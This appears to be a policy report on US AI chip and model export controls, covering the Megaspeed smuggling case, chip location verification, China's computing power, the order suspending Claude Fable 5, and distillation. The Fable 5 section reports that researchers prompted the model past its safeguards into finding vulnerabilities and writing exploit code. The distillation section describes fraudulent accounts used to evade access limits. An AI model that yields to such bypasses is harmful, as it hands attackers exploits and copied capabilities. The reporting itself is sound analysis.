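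The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. The official account of what followed comes from its joint statement with the Justice Department on 16 November 2026, summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department later took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that the handover came in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the Commerce agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

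The case became a political scandal on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies the spying claim. Reuters could not verify it, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

The authorities' findings are much narrower. Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, along with six other people. The American joint statement announced no charges against the company.

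On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, a Singapore unit of Alibaba and four other companies to the Entity List. They were the first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). BIS can list a company because of such a risk without proving a crime. Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

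Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that listing Megaspeed will do almost nothing. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends an Entity List restriction to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. BIS replies that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to be right about the most powerful chips, because the foreign direct product rule for AI chips already applies worldwide. The omission could still leave a gap for weaker foreign-made chips, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out. BIS's delay probably matters more than the footnote, since it listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had cut the company off.

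Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported on loan documents that place Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre tied to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The hardware included a 72-chip rack, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and which Jensen Huang had once claimed was too big to smuggle. How the rack got there is unknown, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

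### Prosecutions and the means to enforce

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two other men. Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against treating the full $2.5 billion as smuggled, because prosecutors describe specific shipments to China worth at least $510 million. But those shipments were all made within a few weeks in April and May 2025, and the indictment also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. The defendants have not been convicted.

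In a smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The government has seized over $50 million in hardware and cash from the wider network, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations.

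BIS has little money for enforcement on this scale. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, of which CNAS estimates about $55 million was for export enforcement. CNAS also estimates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise the BIS budget to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, which would bring in information from inside the supply chain at little cost to BIS.

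More money would not solve BIS's problems abroad, where it has few export control officers and they need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site. In the Megaspeed case, cooperation was poor on both sides. Singapore says it "received limited information or assistance" from American officials during its own 2025 investigation. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that no foreign authority had made a formal request about Speedmatrix, and his ministry clarified three days later that it had not cleared the company.

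Transit countries can do some of the enforcement. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers falsely declared as electronic components and linked the syndicate behind the shipment to at least five cases with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit, according to Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*.

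### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let BIS find out that chips had moved without sending anyone to look. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from using a recorded answer. The server also measures how long the reply took, which limits how far away the chip can be:

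maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because its owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply could mean that the network is congested. Someone who managed to extract the chip's secret key could put another device near the server to answer for it. The method also can't show who is renting a chip and using it remotely.

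The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. That version would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced chips. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, and Commerce would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. According to Eastland, the version that negotiators agreed in early December to attach to the NDAA would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

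Chipmakers object that any new tracking function gives hackers another way in. Supporters reply that modern Nvidia chips can already sign messages to prove their identity, and that researchers have demonstrated this for security purposes on the H100. A location check also doesn't require a remote off switch. These points answer the objection to the basic check, but not the worry that Commerce's study of further safeguards could lead to more intrusive ones.

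The privacy concern is easier to deal with. The reply only has to contain the chip's identity and the signed number, so it reveals nothing about the customer's data or models. The check does reveal the chip's approximate location, which some operators would rather keep secret, but showing that a chip is outside China doesn't require a precise location.

Customers' trust is harder to protect by technical means, because buyers may suspect a hidden function even if none exists. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. Customers in other countries could have similar doubts about a chip that sends information to the US government, and might prefer a non-US supplier if one offered a comparable product.

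An industry group that includes Nvidia also argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia weakened that argument on 30 November 2026, when it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. Nvidia's requirement covers only one type of customer, and the company could drop it, whereas a statute would bind every maker of advanced AI chips.

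## What chip controls have achieved and what they have cost

Chip controls are meant to limit China's supply of advanced chips, so that its developers have less computing power and train weaker models, or train good ones later. China's armed forces and companies would then gain less from AI. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is fairly strong for the early steps, weaker on how much a shortage of computing power holds the models back, and very thin on what the models do for the Chinese military.

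### China's share of computing power

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents. That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million. The estimate of China's share leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would raise it to about 8%.

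A separate Epoch AI estimate from customs records is similar, with about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 ending up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. China's chips are also less concentrated in very large data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Neither estimate covers the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Chinese developers can use more than 8–10% of the world total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing power Chinese customers rent, because cloud providers do not publish that figure.

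A small share could also reflect lower spending. The best sign that the controls matter is that, after the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, official Nvidia exports to China paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of new computing power, at least on paper.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips could have changed this. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked BIS for permission to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, according to House committee records reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). Nvidia could sell 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba and Tencent and a similar number to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. AMD could sell 75,000 chips to the ride-hailing company DiDi. More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon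 lists as linked to the Chinese military, which former official Chris McGuire called "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The Commerce Department replied that its licensing follows the January rule.

Delivering every approved chip would have increased China's AI computing power by more than 40%, and delivering every chip requested would have almost tripled it. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. The approved chips come to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, counting each H200 as one and each AMD MI325X as about 1.3.

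Hardly any of the approved chips have arrived, so the approvals have so far added almost nothing to China's computing power. In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. It said the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

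Both American conditions and Beijing may have held back some of the orders. In December 2025 Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, and considered letting companies import them only if they also bought Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* takes this account from The Information, a technology news site.

### What Huawei can make

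Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimates 2026 production at 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The computing power of Huawei's chips would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% across the uncertainty range. It would about equal that of the H200-class chips that BIS approved.

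American controls on chipmaking equipment help to explain the gap, because they limit SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. SMIC can make denser chips by exposing each layer more times, but this lowers output and raises costs. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

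The control on high-bandwidth memory probably matters more for now. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the control took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower type, which suits them mainly to the stage of inference where the model processes a user's prompt. If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

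That last figure is a forecast, and it depends on how quickly CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's capacity for high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still only 12–18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Other Chinese designers add to the supply. Cambricon, for example, shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). But different makers' chips use different software, and developers can't easily combine them for a single training run.

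### What the shortage does to developers

In a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says Chinese AI is 6 to 18 months behind American AI, mainly because of limited computing power rather than talent (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. Liang also says in the transcript that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and buys all it can find at a reasonable price. OpenAI had nearly 90 times that amount at the end of 2025. Liang was raising money at the time, so he had a reason to describe his company's main problem as one that money could help solve.

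Other researchers in China have made the same complaint. Justin Lin, of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% at best, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. The article also reports that DeepSeek tried to develop a model on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, but the results were not good enough, so it switched to Nvidia chips, allegedly smuggled, for some of the training. Epoch AI adds that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they still could not complete a run.

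This is better evidence than a general complaint because it links a particular model's trouble to the hardware. It doesn't show that American policy was the only cause, since the Chinese government was also pressing companies to buy fewer American chips.

By mid-2026, Chinese chips had proved useful for inference but still performed poorly in training, as Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory speed, which matters most for inference, than in arithmetic speed, which matters more for training. Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so one slow machine can delay the rest. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips in inference but eight to ten in frontier training.

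Training on Chinese chips is nevertheless possible. Meituan, a food delivery company, announced in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion for each token, and only those count towards training compute. Training on 35 trillion tokens of text therefore needed about 6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham calculates that this would take 50,000 older Ascend chips about 33 days, and finds Meituan's account plausible, though outsiders can't verify it. In third-party tests, LongCat performed about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

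Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's best new chips would need roughly 49 days to train a larger model, one the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five. The final run may be only a fifth of the computing that a new model requires, because developers first test many designs on a smaller scale. On this evidence, controls make training slower and more expensive and influence how Chinese developers design their models, but do not prevent training.

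### How far behind the models are

The most capable open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI measured this in May with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

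The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune them to known questions. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because people running private tests often use outside hosting companies, which can run an open model less well than its developer does.

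These lags are short for countries with such different amounts of computing power. The table, from Epoch AI's data, shows that a model's score correlates only loosely with its training compute.

| Model | Developer's country | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
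| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 five months later with less than a hundredth of the compute, though Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. A developer that follows others can skip their failed experiments, use newer methods and train on the outputs of a leading model. Cutting a country's computing power by 90% therefore doesn't reduce its models' performance by 90% or delay them by years.

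The lag also doesn't show what the controls have done. American developers were already ahead when BIS issued its first AI chip rule in October 2022, and they have far more money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The controls may have caused some of that difference, since a company short of chips can serve fewer customers. A short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, because without them Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how good Chinese models would have been with free access to chips. Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad make this harder, because Chinese developers were never completely cut off.

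### From better models to wider use

The main effect of a chip shortage may be to limit how widely a country can use AI, which comparisons of the best models don't measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep an advantage in total computing power. A country can train one excellent model with a modest share of the world's chips, but it needs far more to run that model for every office, factory and laboratory. If this is right, controls limit China's economic gains from AI even when benchmark scores are close.

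The low revenue of Chinese AI firms fits this argument, but weaker demand or lower prices could also explain it. The total figures may also overstate Chinese developers' shortage of inference capacity. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Huawei chips reportedly allocated to DeepSeek could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to its smaller model. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services is about 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day.

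There is much less evidence on military use. Representative Michael McCaul calls the H200 "integral to modern military applications", according to The Star's *Trump's decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026). He may be right that armed forces can use it, but the controls make a difference only if they leave those forces short of chips. An army that only wanted to run an existing model could manage with a small part of China's supply and would presumably get priority. Controls are more likely to matter for military projects that need very large training runs or huge numbers of AI agents.

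### What the controls have cost

Nvidia has borne the most visible cost. In the quarter to April 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and orders that it could no longer use. In the next quarter, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. It sold about $650 million of H20s elsewhere, and its data-centre computing revenue still rose 50% from a year earlier, to $33.8 billion. Nvidia can replace much of its lost business as long as customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, but the larger risk is that it never regains the Chinese market.

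ASML's losses are harder to see. The company said in January 2024 that new restrictions would affect 10–15% of its sales in China that year. China still provided more than a third of its revenue in 2024, partly because Chinese chipmakers were buying permitted machines while they could, which can raise sales before controls lower them.

In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value when export controls hit their Chinese customers. They also found that bank lending to these suppliers fell, as did their profits and employment. The study covers many technologies besides AI chips and predates most of the rules described here. Share prices also reflect what investors feared at the time, which may be more than the companies eventually lost.

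China has retaliated by restricting mineral exports. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced its controls on memory and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025. In 2025 it also cut off rare earths and magnets, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to restart those shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. American tariffs were part of the same dispute, so chip controls did not cause all the damage. But Lutnick's statement implies that Beijing could use minerals to get a chip control relaxed.

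In July 2026 the Chinese embassy warned that the three chip bills heading for the NDAA would bring "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

Beijing blocked some of Nvidia's sales in China, so Nvidia would not have recovered all its business there even if Washington had dropped every control. The Trump administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. China's internet regulator then banned Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that regulators, ostensibly to help domestic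 chipmakers, also banned the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

The controls have probably also helped Huawei, which no longer has to compete with Nvidia's best products in China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. CXMT's shares rose by nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance agreed to buy $7 billion of its products, according to Cunningham. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Much of Huawei's growth also relied on foreign parts, so the rise in revenue overstates how much China can make for itself. Epoch AI notes that a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

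### Denial or managed sales

People who want to deny China advanced chips argue that computing power is the one clear advantage the United States has left. The Atlantic Council points out that China has skilled researchers, plentiful data and more than twice America's electricity generation, so selling it chips would supply what it is short of. Representative Brian Mast cites DeepSeek as a warning that even America's "second best or third best chips" could be good enough for China to win. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the United States should keep its controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. If that is right, refusing to sell chips leaves China with less computing power for years.

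Some supporters of denying chips to China don't expect this to stop its AI efforts. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt those efforts, and only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative. It considers both exceedingly difficult.

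Supporters of selling older chips to China focus on the long-term competition between chipmakers. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser when the H200 decision was made, said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). On this view, every H200 sold in China takes revenue from Huawei and keeps Chinese engineers working with Nvidia's software. Each sale also helps fund Nvidia's next generation of chips and gives the US government 25% of the proceeds, while China stays a generation behind because it can't buy the newest chips.

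The software point is the strongest part of this case. American developers helped make Nvidia's software good by reporting faults and demanding improvements. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei if a lack of Nvidia chips forces them to use Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has already called training on domestic chips one of its biggest strategic bets and expects Huawei to deliver chips for this training by early 2027, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026).

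Critics reply that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States sells it. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, calls the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips "a delusion". James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military, agrees that Beijing doesn't want to depend on Nvidia, but concludes that the H200 decision matters less than either side claims. Beijing's ban on the H20 supports both men. If the Chinese government rations American chips to protect Huawei, selling more will take little business from it.

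The two sides disagree mainly about substitution: how much Chinese computing power each American chip replaces. This can be written as:

net gain to China = computing power delivered × (1 − substitution rate)

The substitution rate is the share of the delivered computing power that China would otherwise have got from Huawei, smugglers or foreign data centres. If all the approved chips arrived, they would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents. At a substitution rate of 10%, China's net gain would be 792,000, and the case for blocking the sales would be strong. At 80%, the net gain would be only 176,000, and Nvidia's revenue might justify the sales.

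In the short run, H200 sales would probably replace few Huawei chips. Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, so if it can sell all of them anyway, the H200s would add to its output rather than replace it. They might replace more of the chips that are smuggled or rented. Over five years, H200 sales could replace more Huawei chips, because lost revenue and fewer software users could slow Huawei down. On present evidence, the short-term case for denying the sales is stronger than the case for allowing them, but the long-term effect is uncertain.

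To measure the rate, researchers would need a delivery of known size. They could then compare Huawei's prices and unsold stock before and after it, along with the black-market price of Nvidia chips, the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the share of their training they do on Ascend. The H200 approvals could have provided such a test if more chips had arrived. Rented computing power is the largest gap in the data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot fill this gap without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The customer records required under the November 2026 rule could give BIS its first reliable figures.

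## Export controls on AI models

Model weights are much easier to move than chips. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can send the 800-gigabyte file from the earlier example abroad in about 11 minutes. The sender keeps the original, and the recipient can make any number of free copies. The files for open-weight models are already public, so regulators have no shipment to license.

Most foreign customers of closed models only exchange text with the developer's server, so controls on exporting model weights don't affect them. Controls on access have to cover millions of users whom the developer knows only by an email address.

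### Category 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was mostly about chips, also added model weights to the Commerce Control List as category 4E091. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new category covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and exporters would have needed authorisation to send them to a broad set of countries. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to some weights that developers abroad trained on chips made with American technology.

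The exemptions were broad. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could have sent weights to any country not under an arms embargo. Open weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the most powerful open model, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. BIS also planned to set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad.

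Training compute was a poor guide to which weights were important to control. By Epoch AI's estimates, the threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher with far less compute. The exemption for weaker closed models would have depended on how BIS measured a model's power. If BIS had used benchmark scores, a leading model's weights might have become exempt within months, because open models soon reach similar scores. The weights would have stayed controlled much longer if BIS had used training compute, since the best Chinese open models reach those scores with far less compute.

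Category 4E091 was never tested in practice. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and BIS suspended enforcement that month (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The category stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule on remote access removed both it and the related foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight.

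The November rule still affects some access to AI models because its limit on rented computing power also counts capacity used by non-Chinese customers that supply models to Chinese companies. A Singapore start-up selling a chatbot service to firms in Shenzhen could therefore create a licensing problem for whoever ships chips to its data centre, although no rule lists the chatbot itself.

### The order against Fable 5

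The US government restricted a particular model in June 2026. Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

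A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. But this is the restricted company's own account, and the government did not publish its evidence when it issued the order.

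On 26 June Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Secretary Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, ending a standoff that *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) counts as 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate small model that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, so the export control in effect obtained a safety commitment that Congress had not required.

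The directive's legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The legal publication Lawfare found the framework at least "facially plausible", because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

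It is doubtful that a chatbot's answer releases any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Category 4E091 would not have solved the problem even if BIS had enforced it, because it controlled weights and Anthropic was selling access. The letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet it covered almost every foreigner. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

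The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, also objects that users can hide their location with a commercial VPN and that nothing in the order prevented an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. Businesses would also have had trouble keeping foreigners from using the model, since many build models into internal tools that staff of several nationalities share.

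Limits based on who owns a corporate customer are easier to apply. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Large customers sign contracts and have ownership records, so a developer can check most of them. A buyer can still get around the limit by using a reseller.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a policy problem when a company distills a competitor's model without permission, because the company gains some of the results of expensive research without holding the weights.

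In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was getting around its access restrictions to distil its models.

If the replies collected in such a campaign averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the training text in the earlier example. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could help a great deal in the later stages of training, when a model that already knows the language learns to work through problems or use software tools. At $15 per million tokens, the replies would cost about $240,000, which is very cheap for a large set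 of worked solutions.

The allegations rest mainly on the developers' own account records, which outsiders can't inspect, and both companies would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. Distillation probably explains part of the short lag between Chinese and American models, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

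Developers have begun to defend their models against distillation. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 sends some requests that look like distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This gives copiers worse training material, but it also gives worse answers to honest customers whose requests look similar.

In April 2026 the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It proposed sharing intelligence with developers, helping them coordinate their defences, and looking for ways to hold those responsible accountable. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill to identify foreign companies that extract key features of closed American models and punish them, including with sanctions. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusations.

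Sharing information is the most promising of these measures, because a network of false accounts that one developer has blocked can move to another developer's service. Adding the companies that copy models to the Entity List would do less, because Chinese companies already need a licence for advanced chips and listing them wouldn't stop them from opening accounts under other names.

Treating access to a model as an export because it makes distillation possible would be a much larger step. The Commerce Department may argue for this, but the argument is unlikely to succeed, according to the Harvard Law Review. Programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The possibility of distillation seems no stronger a reason to treat access to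 a model as one.

### Keeping weights from thieves

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without further training. Export law adds little protection against this, since theft is already a crime and a thief would ignore licensing requirements. In practice, protection depends on the developer's own security.

Weights can leak without a sophisticated attack. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. An employee with access to weights could also copy them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China, though he took technical documents rather than weights.

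In 2024 researchers at RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations |

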